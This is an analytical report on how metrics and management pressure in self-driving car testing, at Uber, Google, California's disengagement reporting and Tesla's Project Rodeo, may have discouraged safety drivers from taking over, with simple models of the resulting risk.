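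Some employees heard that the unit wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. That is hard to reconcile with its own explanation, because running more cars with the same staff lowers the labour cost per mile whether or not anyone intended to save money. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles Uber could log with a pair of drivers. According to Techyes (2019), Uber also says it made the decision before Khosrowshahi became chief executive. If so, his demonstration ride can't have been the reason, although the change took effect after he arrived.

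One safety driver emailed concerns to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit. A software engineer compared the tablet work to drivers "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time". Jonathan Barentine, who trained the Tempe drivers, told Wired that a solo driver would typically test only more mature software, partly because it needs fewer takeovers. He also said his colleagues in training were "very uneasy".

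Two drivers whom Uber fired for using phones partly blame the switch to one person per car. On his first day alone, Adam Caplinger took a photo at a red light in Pittsburgh and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car moved off, which he didn't remember doing. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the Tempe office's poster warning drivers about phones, photographed an aircraft's trail. Both say they would never have used their phones with someone beside them. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and the NTSB also described the second person as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. It concluded that the switch had removed a layer of protection and given the remaining driver more to do.

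### The pressure for miles

Employees told Wired that throughout 2017 company leaders demanded that drivers "crush miles". Barentine called the mileage goals "pretty purposely outrageous". The test fleet had driven one million miles by September and two million by December. By the end of the year, Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. Business Insider, citing half a dozen employees and internal documents, reports that Meyhofer wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures such as miles driven.

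This pressure seems to have reached drivers informally. Drivers never had personal mileage goals, according to CityLab, but Ryan Kelley, who drove in Pittsburgh, felt that some managers wanted him to skip breaks. Kelley told Business Insider that in December 2017 his team was not supposed to stop for the toilet: "They made it clear you probably should hold it." Uber says that drivers could take paid breaks of 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed them.

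Kelley said that stopping could disrupt the software, which might then need up to an hour of rebooting or troubleshooting. On the night of the crash, the test car took about 23.5 minutes to complete the 11.2-mile Tempe loop. At that pace, an hour's delay would mean nearly 30 fewer miles of testing. A takeover caused far less delay. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging. She took control, tagged the event and switched the software back on ten seconds later.

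A manager who wanted more miles therefore had a strong reason to discourage breaks but hardly any reason to discourage takeovers. Takeovers did count against the unit's target of 13 miles per intervention, which it was struggling to reach before Khosrowshahi's ride. But neither the NTSB nor the drivers who gave interviews describe managers holding individuals to that target. The pressure for miles more likely harmed drivers' attention than their willingness to brake, because someone who has gone hours without a proper break will miss hazards.

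### Rewards and penalties

Uber's bonus programme rewarded drivers for professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership. The driver in the crash received the award for the last quarter of 2017. The criteria did not include miles, smoothness or interventions. They were vague enough that a supervisor could have treated a needless takeover as unprofessional or a prompt one as initiative, but the NTSB does not record how supervisors scored drivers.

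After the crash, an internal audit advised Uber to revise its measures of driver performance "while incentivizing safety". This implies that the old measures did too little to reward safety, but it doesn't show that Uber paid drivers not to intervene. Neither the NTSB's reports nor the drivers who spoke to Wired, CityLab and Business Insider describe such a bonus.

The award apparently didn't depend much on whether the driver watched the road, either. She worked alone for nearly 75 percent of that quarter, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at video of her before the crash.

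Uber's disciplinary scheme had three levels. Hitting a kerb counted as negligence and led to retraining. Speeding or running a red light counted as serious, and another offence within 90 days could lead to dismissal. Using a phone while operating a test car counted as critical and meant dismissal. The examples do not include takeovers, but the first level could have discouraged abrupt ones, since a driver who swerves to avoid something may well hit a kerb.

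Before the Tempe crash, one driver took control and steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, but struck a parked car. The NTSB does not say whether Uber disciplined that driver. If it did, other drivers could have concluded that a botched intervention would count against them, even though ignoring a hazard usually has no consequences.

### When drivers were supposed to take over

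The accident report's footnote that drivers should intervene only if circumstances were "truly collision-imminent" could be read as a rule that directly suppressed takeovers. Following it literally in Tempe would have left the driver almost no time to prevent the crash. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, even braking at the car's limit would have avoided the crash only if the driver had reacted within about a tenth of a second. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, but that meant acting before the software recognised any emergency.

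Other documents make the literal reading unlikely. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, has a fuller version of the sentence that omits the word "only" and refers to emergencies that exceeded the software's braking limits, for which Uber relied mainly on the driver. The sentence seems to mean that the driver should handle real emergencies and ignore the software's false alarms. The NTSB's operations report describes a much broader duty. Drivers had to be ready to take control "for any reason", including when the car ran a red light, strayed into another lane or left its route. The tablet also had an "Autonomy" icon specifically for takeovers in non-hazardous situations.

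The drivers' behavior fits the broader duty. According to leaked figures from March 2017, they took over about once a mile, far more often than collisions could have been imminent. Brad Templeton's assumption that safety drivers intervene at any sign of risk was therefore probably close to the truth. The footnote is weak evidence that Uber told its drivers to wait.

Drivers could still have been unsure whether the car would slow down when a pedestrian was some distance ahead and the car had not yet reacted, which was a common situation. While the car was moving, the tablet showed its route and progress. Drivers could not tell from that display whether the software had recognised the pedestrian and was about to slow the car, or had missed the pedestrian.

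### Phones and spot-checks

Uber's test cars had a camera facing the driver. The company told the NTSB that managers checked recordings at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It kept records only when a check found something, so it couldn't document how many checks it had done.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its own disciplinary scheme called for dismissal. It is hard to judge from this figure how common the problem was without knowing how many recordings Uber reviewed.

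Barentine told Wired that regular checks, ride-alongs and improvement plans for weak performers seemed to lapse in Tempe. A supervisor there said that managers didn't want drivers to feel spied on and mostly trusted them to monitor themselves. This left much of the supervision to colleagues who might happen to look over from a passing car. Drivers no longer had a colleague in the passenger seat, who had been best placed to notice them using a phone.

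Monotony made drivers more tempted to use their phones. A former Tempe driver told CityLab that an hour or two could go by without a takeover, and that it was easy to think the car would react if anything happened. The NTSB calls this tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails "automation complacency". On the night of the crash, the driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. One look lasted 26.5 seconds.

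The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It listed weak risk assessment, poor supervision and a lack of measures against complacency among Uber's contributing failures. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for road-testing risks. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Uber also failed to follow its policy of drug-testing drivers after a crash when the Tempe crash occurred. The NTSB's other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

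Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (ISHN). An Arizona prosecutor, however, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and said police should investigate the driver further (Fortune, 2019).

The decision rule applies to a driver who has seen a possible hazard and must choose whether to react. The driver in Tempe looked up about a second before the impact, so her case is not evidence that a bonus or a target persuaded a driver not to intervene. Production pressure is more likely to have contributed through staffing and supervision. Uber wanted more cars on the road, so it left one person in each and then rarely checked what that person was doing.

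### Robbie Miller's warning

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing-operations group, sent an 890-word email to Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers. He warned that the software was dangerous and that Uber kept on drivers who repeatedly made mistakes, according to The Information, which made the email public that December. Miller also wrote that several of the drivers had not been "properly vetted or trained" (MyJoyOnline) and called for "a culture rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018).

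According to Miller's figures, reported by Smart Cities Dive, Uber's cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles, and drivers had to take over every one to three miles. He also complained that Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove on the pavement.

At Miller's rate of one collision per 15,000 miles, Uber's cars would have had more than 130 collisions in their first two million miles, but the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode up to March 2018. Miller may have included manual driving and minor scrapes, or the rate may have risen by early 2018. Wired reports that he complained of drivers damaging cars nearly every other day in February, which suggests that he was thinking of recent months.

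Miller wanted Uber to put a second person back in every car and run a much smaller fleet. He thought Uber could cut the fleet by as much as 85% and still collect the safety data it needed. If mileage fell in proportion, its cars would have driven about 12,600 miles a week instead of 84,000. If he was right, most of the miles Uber was pushing its drivers to log added risk to the public but little useful data. Some drivers seem to have felt the same way. A former engineer told Business Insider that drivers thought they were driving "around in circles" and that their feedback changed nothing.

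Uber later said that its safety review after the crash had included Miller's concerns. Five days was probably too little time to retrain drivers or restore two-person crews, but the company could have parked most of the cars in an afternoon.

None of the reported charges is that managers discouraged takeovers. If anything, Miller thought Uber was too lenient with its drivers.

### Speaking up

Kelley thought the opposite, at least about his own case. After three hours of hard braking in December 2017, he was sitting with his head between his knees when, he says, the manager responsible for safety remarked that the drivers were "just faking it". Kelley brought an emergency-room diagnosis to work the next day and reported the remark to human resources. Uber denies that the manager accused anyone of faking. The manager later took drivers off the route. On 26 January 2018 Uber fired Kelley for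 letting the car roll through a stop sign on 3 January and failing to report it.

Kelley told Business Insider that the incident never happened, that Uber never showed him the video, and that he lost his job because he was "a squeaky wheel". Uber says he first denied the incident, then admitted fault and apologised. The timing fits both retaliation and an ordinary dismissal, and there is no good way to tell which it was without the video. Under the disciplinary scheme, a first offence comparable to running a red light might have led only to retraining, so either his alleged failure to report the incident or something else was a major reason for the dismissal.

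Whatever Uber's real reason for dismissing Kelley, drivers who thought he had lost his job for complaining would have been less likely to report the next problem, whether needless braking or a car that failed to brake. Several of the ten current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider said people who raised safety concerns or questioned decisions were labelled disloyal and ended up on what one called a "hit list". A software developer said he met resistance when he asked managers to collect data on what the car could not yet do.

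Uber's staff survey from October 2018, a leaked copy of which Business Insider saw, was much more positive. 83% of the unit's employees said that it valued safety in developing self-driving technology, and 82% felt able to report safety concerns without retaliation. Another 14% were neutral on reporting, which leaves about 4% who did not feel safe to speak out. That would be about 44 people in a unit of 1,100, so the survey and the ten interviews can both be accurate.

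But the survey took place seven months after the crash, when the unit had strong reason to emphasise safety, and it left out most of the people who had driven the cars. Uber had dismissed all its Tempe staff by June, and according to Wired it laid off another 100 drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco that summer. The survey can't establish whether the 254 drivers in Tempe had felt free to speak in March, though the engineers and managers who remained in October may well have felt free to do so.

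## Counting miles without a takeover: Google's early challenge and California's reports

Uber had a target for miles per takeover, but there is no good evidence that it held individual drivers to it. In two other cases, takeovers became the measure of performance. Google's founders set their first self-driving team a challenge in which a 100-mile run failed if the driver took over even once. California required companies to report takeover figures each year, and the press used them to rank the companies.

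### Google's ten routes

In early 2009, Larry Page and Sergey Brin challenged the first engineers of the Google Self-Driving Car Project, which later became Waymo, to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a human intervention or a disengagement. The routes included the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Lake Tahoe. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), the team completed the first by December 2009 and the last about nine months later.

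Waymo mentions no prize for finishing the challenge. Anthony Levandowski, who led hardware development, eventually received about $120 million, but The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* attributes that to a stake in the self-driving division's value. Even without a prize, a new team had good reason to try to pass a test set by the company's founders.

Waymo also doesn't give the number of failed attempts, which greatly affects what the feat proves. Suppose the software needed a takeover every 50 miles on average, at random. The chance of a clean 100-mile run would be e^(−100/50), or about 14%. If the team abandoned each attempt at the first takeover and started again, it would need about seven attempts per route and could finish all ten routes in roughly 3,200 miles of driving. To have an even chance of completing all ten at the first attempt, the car would have to average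 about 1,440 miles between takeovers. A team with either version of the software could truthfully report 1,000 miles without a takeover, though one version would be nearly 30 times as reliable as the other.

When a run has to be clean, a takeover also sets the team back further the later it happens. If takeovers happen every 50 miles on average, a team at the start of a route can expect to drive about 319 miles, counting restarts, before it completes a clean run. A takeover at mile 10 sets the team back only about 11 miles, because most attempts that get that far fail anyway. At mile 95 the team expects to need only 35 more miles, so a takeover sets it back about 284. Measured in lost miles, F, the penalty for a false alarm in the decision rule, is about 26 times as high at mile 95 as at mile 10, while the harm from missing a real hazard stays the same. The driver therefore has the strongest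 reason to wait in the last few miles, possibly after hours of watching the road.

When Brad Templeton praised Google's result on his blog in *Google robocar breakthrough* (2010), an anonymous reader replied that human supervision made it a "rigged demo". Templeton disagreed because Google had been open about the supervising drivers, and he thought 1,000 miles "without the human wanting to take the wheel" was impressive. But a run without a takeover shows only that the human did not take the wheel. A driver who wanted to take over but held off because the run was going well would have produced the same result.

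### What happened on the freeway in 2011

The best-documented example of risk-taking at the project comes from the year after the challenge ended. The Truth About Cars quotes The New Yorker's account, in which Levandowski had modified the software so he could take cars on off-limits routes. Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, objected. After a shouting match, the two men rode in a self-driving Prius so that Levandowski could show why his approach was necessary.

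On the freeway, the Prius boxed in a Camry near an on-ramp. A human driver could easily have slowed down and let the Camry merge, but Google had not prepared the software for this, and the two cars sped on side by side. The Camry's driver swerved onto the shoulder, then back to the left, and spun across the freeway into the median. Levandowski, acting as the safety driver, swerved hard to miss the Camry and injured Taylor's spine so badly that Taylor needed several operations. They did not go back to check on the other driver. KQED adds that Levandowski later emailed colleagues a video of the near-collision and defended it as valuable data.

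Braking lightly a few seconds earlier would probably have prevented all of this, and a driver on a clean run would be tempted to put off that sort of takeover. Levandowski had no clean run to protect that day, and let the car continue because he wanted to win an argument about what it could do. The incident shows how much harm a late takeover can do, including to people inside the car, but it isn't evidence that the ten routes led anyone to delay taking over.

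Former Google executives told The New Yorker that the project had more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. Google played down the accidents and insisted that its cars were safe. The executives did not link any of the accidents to the ten routes, and California did not yet require companies to report collisions. One former executive said that "something happened" many times because a Google car drove erratically, though without hitting anyone. If the safety driver did not take over either, such an event would not appear in a count of takeovers or crashes.

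### What California asked companies to count

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements each year to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the testing permits. For a car with a test driver, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode that followed a detected fault in the self-driving system or was made because "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to take control immediately. For a driverless car, the definition covered cases in which someone had to deactivate the system for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

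Each report covered 1 December to 30 November and gave every car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode. For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, whether the car had a driver, who or what initiated it, and the cause, in language a non-technical person could understand.

The word "requires" left much to each company's judgement. If a driver braked for a pedestrian and it later turned out that the car had detected the pedestrian and was about to slow down, the company had to decide whether safety had required the takeover. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures that each company had to determine for itself what counted as a disengagement. Thirty-eight companies held permits to test with safety drivers at the time, so there could have been almost as many definitions.

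Even the DMV has described the rule in different ways. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes a disengagement as the safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or "other concern". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the rules that have since replaced the reports, describes the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". This second description is much wider than the text of the rule, which did not mention precautionary or routine interventions.

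Some companies may have narrowed the definition by using simulation. After a takeover, engineers can replay the recording and simulate what the car would have done without the driver's intervention. If the simulated car stops in time, the company can argue that safety did not require the takeover. The new rules on system failures, discussed below, require companies to report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" of the likely outcome. The DMV probably added this clause because it thought companies were using simulations to justify leaving events out of their reports.

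### How the figures became a ranking

Miles per disengagement is easy to calculate, and the press did so every year. In February 2018, Insurance Journal reported that Waymo was "out ahead of rivals" on what it called a key measure of autonomous driving performance. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) noted that Waymo had publicised its improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. The post picked out Waymo and Cruise as the only companies whose numbers suggested real capability, and called Apple's "absolutely ridiculous". It also called disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams reported different things, so a strange number could have reflected how a company counted as much as how its cars performed.

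The companies were inconsistent about the ranking too. When the 2020 figures came out, The Robot Report quoted a blog post in which Cruise advertised one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles for the year and none in the last three months. The word "reportable" implies that Cruise's drivers also made takeovers that it did not have to report. Waymo, which had publicised its progress two years earlier, wrote on Twitter that the metrics were of limited value for judging its system or comparing it with other companies' systems.

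The most recent figures cover the year to 30 November 2025, and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* compares three of the companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, said that Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". The group opposes a ballot measure backed by Uber, Nuro's partner. Its claim treats Nuro's average of 646 miles between disengagements as a maximum. If disengagements occur at random at that average rate, about a third of the gaps between them will be longer than 700 miles. Nuro's average had fallen from 2,044 miles the year before. Worse software could explain the drop, but so could harder streets or a request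 to drivers to be more careful.

Zoox's lead over Waymo is too large to be chance, even though it rests on only 20 events, but it doesn't show that Zoox had the better car. The DMV does not require disengagement reports for cars operating under a deployment permit, so a company's most mature driving can drop out of the figures once it has a permit. The count also excludes hard braking unless the driver takes over, and sudden braking and swerving injured test drivers at both companies in 2024 and 2025. The DMV published the figures with a warning that they were not meant for comparing companies.

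### How to halve the rate without changing the software

An imaginary company drives 100,000 test miles a year on roads with a 35 mph limit. Over those miles, its cars get into 100 doubtful situations, such as approaching a stopped van without slowing down. The software would brake a moment later in only 50 of them, and the driver can't tell which ones.

In the first year, drivers take over immediately in all 100 situations, and the company reports one takeover per 1,000 miles. In the second year, a manager asks the drivers to wait one more second before taking over. The car slows down by itself in 50 of the situations, so the drivers take over only in the other 50, and the company reports one takeover per 2,000 miles.

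The extra second can cause a crash. At 35 mph, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 31 metres. If the van is 40 metres away when the driver first has doubts, and the driver acts immediately, the car stops about 9 metres short of it. If the driver waits one more second, the car hits the van at about 23 mph.

Most hazards allow more time than that. Suppose that when the software would not have braked, an early takeover fails to prevent a crash once in 1,000 cases and a late one fails once in 50:

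| | Drivers act immediately | Drivers wait one second |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful situations | 100 | 100 |
| Takeovers | 100 | 50 |
| Miles per takeover | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected crashes per year | 0.05 | 1 |

The score is twice as good and the crash risk is twenty times as high. The factor of twenty means little in itself because the failure rates are invented, but the score will improve while the crash risk rises whenever later takeovers fail more often. There is also a better than one in three chance that the second year will pass without a crash, which would leave the managers with a better figure to publish and no sign that the risk had risen.

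The company could get the same figure without any danger if it let drivers take over as early as they like, replayed all 100 takeovers in simulation, and reported only the 50 in which the car would not have braked. An outsider who sees the rate double from 1,000 to 2,000 miles per reported takeover can't tell whether the company improved its software, reclassified its takeovers or made its drivers wait.

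### Did the count reward waiting?

Counting disengagements makes a car look worse when its safety driver is cautious. Companies told the DMV that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate a failure, particularly in tests with a safety driver. The DMV agreed, writing that its new data should reflect actual performance problems and not "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". If conservative practices make a company's published figure worse, the company has a reason to discourage them, and the simplest way is to have drivers wait until they are surer they need to take over.

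This account of the incentive is sound, but it doesn't show that drivers responded to it. California published totals for companies, not individual drivers, so any pressure on drivers would have had to come from managers who set targets or questioned takeovers. Companies could also leave precautionary takeovers out of their reports, which was safer than discouraging them. The loose definition made the ranking unreliable, but it may also have protected drivers from pressure, because unreported takeovers could not hurt a company's figure. A strict rule that counted every takeover would have made the figures easier to compare but given companies more reason to discourage takeovers.

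Waymo's public objection was also narrower than the safety argument. It wrote that the metrics gave little insight into what its system could do, but it did not claim that they made testing more dangerous.

Defenders of the reports can point to Claims Journal (2020), which called the data a selective snapshot but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Counting crashes, the obvious alternative, takes far too long. According to a RAND Corporation report quoted by Consumer Watchdog, self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. All the permit holders in California together drove just over 9 million test miles in the latest reporting year.

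The defence is strongest for large differences. In the example, waiting changed the rate by a factor of two, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a gap of that size between two companies. The gap between Zoox and Nuro is a factor of 94. Differences in definitions, routes and drivers could explain much of it, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

If low takeover rates indicate safe cars, companies that report them should also have fewer crashes per mile. Most test fleets drive too little to check this. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had roughly one crash or incident per 50,000 to 80,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet with Nuro's mileage would average two or three a year, but chance alone could produce anywhere from zero to six in a given year.

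Comparing a single company's figures over several years would be more informative, because its definition of a disengagement is more likely to stay the same. Better software should reduce both takeovers and crashes, whereas telling drivers to wait should reduce takeovers but increase crashes. The DMV received reports of both for years, but when it explained why it was abolishing disengagement reports, it relied on industry comments rather than a comparison of the two rates.

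### What replaced the reports

The DMV at first planned to count more takeovers. Earlier draft wording in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) would have required companies to report nearly all disengagements monthly, including those that happened only because the test driver "determines it to be appropriate". The main exceptions were planned tests and cars reaching the edge of their permitted area. Companies would also have had to categorize each disengagement, so readers could have separated precautionary takeovers from failures, but every precautionary takeover would still have been on the public record. The industry collectively opposed the plan, and the DMV dropped it.

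The California DMV abolished disengagement reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 and announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules took effect the same day, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a notice for manufacturers. The new reporting duties began 120 days later, on 26 August. Teamsters California, a union body, is suing the DMV, but the dispute is about driverless trucks, not these reports, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

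Under the California DMV's final text, a company testing with safety drivers must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. For driverless tests, companies report cases in which a car gets stuck and a person has to move it. They file both kinds of report monthly, along with the miles driven, so journalists can still calculate a rate and rank companies by it.

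This is clearly better for safety drivers. If the system was working properly, a driver who brakes because a child is standing near the kerb does not add to the company's figures, so these reports give managers no reason to object.

The weakness of the new definition is that the company has to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose an attentive driver had taken over in Tempe four seconds before the impact. The takeover would plainly have counted under California's old definition, because safe operation required it. Under the new one, Uber could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned, because the software was following its design when it assumed that a bicycle would keep to its lane. The DMV could have replied that the definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". It is not obvious who would have won, and a company that wanted to report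 few disengagements would have good reason to read the rule narrowly.

### A public count of hard braking

The new rules also require companies to report hard braking by the software during tests. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The monthly report includes the time and place, the car's identification number, the speed lost and the highest braking rate. It also includes the type of object that triggered the braking, how far away it was, and how fast the car was closing on it.

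This creates a new reason to brake less. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph, braking at 8 m/s² stops the car with nearly 5 metres to spare, and the company has to report the event. If the software caps braking just below 5 m/s², the company has no braking event to report, but the car hits the obstacle at about 15 mph. No engineer would deliberately choose that result, but one could easily choose the cap after reviewing a month of hard brakes that mostly turned out to be unnecessary.

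The DMV was aware of part of this problem. It narrowed the definition because an earlier version would have captured "benign safety maneuvers" that could show a car responding properly, and it worried that the public would misread them. It limited the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. The rule therefore creates no incentive to brake less on slower streets, where cars meet most pedestrians.

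But the report does not show whether the car was right to brake. The DMV had proposed requiring companies that apply for driverless permits to explain the cause of each braking event and how they had fixed it. It dropped the requirement because the reviews would take too much work. Applicants must still report the events, so a company that wants permission to expand benefits directly from having fewer to report.

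Companies must say in the reports whether the software perceived a vehicle, a vulnerable road user, an object on the road, a roadside object or "no recognized object". Braking for no recognised object is more likely to be a false alarm, so a ranking based only on those events would discourage necessary braking less than one based on all events. It would still penalise a car that correctly braked for something it could not identify, and a company could lower its figure by having the software assign every detection to a recognised category.

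The strength of the incentive will depend on how people use the data. The rule sets no limit on the number of hard brakes, and companies can ask to keep parts of their submissions confidential. If the press starts publishing miles per hard brake, as it did with miles per disengagement, a company will be able to improve its figure by changing a single software setting.

A car that brakes too little does not appear in the braking data. Uber's car in Tempe was slowing at little more than 1 m/s² in the second before it hit Elaine Herzberg, far below California's threshold. Under the new rules, a company would have to report such a crash as a collision, but it would have nothing to report if the pedestrian had jumped clear and the safety driver had not taken over.

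## Tesla's miles per intervention and drivers told to wait

California published takeover figures once a year, but in 2023 Tesla's engineers could watch their own change in real time on 85-inch screens in their workspace, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. A Tesla owners' forum reproduces the passage under the heading *Cars that learn from humans*.

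The figures came from cars running Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla sells to customers. Despite the name, FSD is a Level 2 system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over.

### A daily score

Until then, FSD had mainly followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Dhaval Shroff's team was adding a neural network that chose a path by imitating what people had done in similar situations. By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and the team trained the network only on clips of good human driving. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Passengers give five stars for a ride that felt good, so this standard favours smoothness, though it also rules out crashes.

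Musk also chose to measure progress by the number of miles that cars on FSD travelled without a human intervening. He wanted the latest figure on the first slide at every meeting, and he told the engineers to treat it like the score in a video game. When drivers kept grabbing the wheel in the same circumstances, such as during a merge, the engineers changed the rules or the network, and they banged a gong each time a fix worked.

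Much of this is sensible engineering, since a cluster of takeovers at merges is good evidence of a fault. The score also put little pressure on drivers. Most cars running FSD belonged to customers, who could take over whenever they felt nervous. They had no stake in Tesla's average, so they lacked the reason to hold off that an engineer had at mile 95 of one of Google's clean runs.

But the score could still mislead the engineers, because drivers intervene only when they notice something and dislike it. Many owners won't object if the car does 45 mph in a 35 mph zone, so speeding hardly lowers the score. Excessive caution may lower it. In April 2023 Musk took a 25-minute test drive without touching the wheel, but he tapped the accelerator a couple of times when he thought the car was too cautious, including at a four-way stop. Isaacson does not say whether Tesla counted such taps as interventions.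 If it did, a car that waited too long for its turn would score worse than one that pushed ahead.

The drive persuaded Musk to move more resources to the neural network. At an average of 25 mph, it would have covered about 10 miles. Software that needed takeovers at random, averaging one every 10 miles, would complete more than a third of 10-mile drives without any.

### Project Rodeo

In October 2024 Business Insider reported on Project Rodeo, a group of Tesla employees who tested FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system, on public roads. Business Insider interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three Autopilot engineers in California, Florida and Texas, most of whom asked to remain anonymous. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) describes several teams within the project. A "golden manual" team followed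 the rules strictly and drove without any driver assistance. A "critical intervention" team let the software drive and took over only to prevent a collision.

The critical-intervention drivers were among the most experienced in the project. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver* quotes passages in which three of them and five other drivers who knew the team's work said that the team let the software continue even after it made a mistake. Drivers and internal documents described cars rolling through red lights, swerving into other lanes and breaking speed limits. The drivers said they left FSD in control because supervisors encouraged them to avoid taking over.

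The Tesla accounts are much stronger evidence of suppressed takeovers than the ambiguous footnote in the Uber accident report, because several people independently described the same training and the engineers explained why it existed. A former Autopilot engineer said the team wanted to know what led the car to a decision, and that drivers who intervened too early ended the recording before the moment that mattered. Another compared early takeovers to a parent who never lets go of a child's bicycle. But a test car that fails can hit someone who never agreed to take part, while a child who falls off a bicycle is usually the one who gets hurt.

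One former tester was driving with his trainer when the car came within three feet of a cyclist before he braked. The frightened cyclist jumped off his bike. The tester said the car had "lunged at" the cyclist and that he could only brake hard. His trainer told him the late reaction was "perfect". Braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within three feet only if it is traveling at about 8 mph or less. If the tester's distance is accurate, the car must have been moving slowly or heading slightly to one side of the cyclist, or the cyclist avoided being hit by jumping.

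John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said nobody told him to deliberately break the law but that Tesla strongly implied it. He said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched "the white line" before slamming on the brakes. If he meant the stop line at a junction, a car arriving at 30 mph would stop about 11 metres beyond it, probably past the crosswalk and well into the junction.

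None of the people interviewed had been in a crash. That is somewhat reassuring, since the drivers were alert and expected the car to fail, unlike the Uber driver in Tempe. One described "running on adrenaline" throughout an eight-hour shift. But nine drivers is a small sample. If each had worked for a year, their clean record would still be compatible with a rate of one crash for every three years of driving, and the cyclist's escape suggests that some of them came close to crashing.

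Neither Braga nor Electrek reports a response from Tesla to these accounts.

### Waiting for data and waiting for a score

The Rodeo engineers wanted drivers to wait before taking over so that the engineers could collect data. A company might also want drivers to wait so that its miles per intervention look better. Both motives delay takeovers, but they change the rule for when to take over in different ways.

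Suppose a driver has doubts about what the car is doing and can either take over now or wait one second. Let p be the chance that the car will not recover by itself. A driver who waits can still take over late, but in the earlier example of a company that told its drivers to wait, late takeovers failed once in 50 cases and early ones once in 1,000. If a crash counts as 999 units of harm and a needless takeover as 1, waiting adds about 19 units of expected harm when the car won't recover. The driver should take over as soon as p exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

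Now suppose every takeover costs the driver s units because it lowers a score. If the car isn't going to recover, the driver will have to take over anyway and will lose those units either way. Waiting saves them only if the car recovers, so the threshold becomes:

**p > (1 + s) / (1 + s + 19)**

Data works differently. If the recording of what the software does next is worth d units, an early takeover loses that value whether or not the car would have recovered. The threshold becomes:

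**p > (1 + d) / (1 + 19)**

| Extra cost of acting early | Threshold when protecting a score | Threshold when collecting data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | 34% | 50% |
| 25 | 58% | above 100% |

However much the score matters to drivers, they will take over before they are 100% certain that the car won't recover, because waiting gains them nothing once failure is certain. Drivers collecting data can have a reason to wait even then, because the engineers want to see the failure. This fits reports that Rodeo drivers let the software continue after it had already made a mistake.

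The data motive for waiting largely ends once the software's decision is clear, for example when the car starts to enter a junction on red. Another second of driving then adds little to the recording, so d falls close to zero and the driver should brake. A careful company could define that point for each kind of test and choose only situations in which the car would still have plenty of room to stop. Bernal's white line may have been an attempt to define such a point, but by the time the car reached it, the car no longer had that room.

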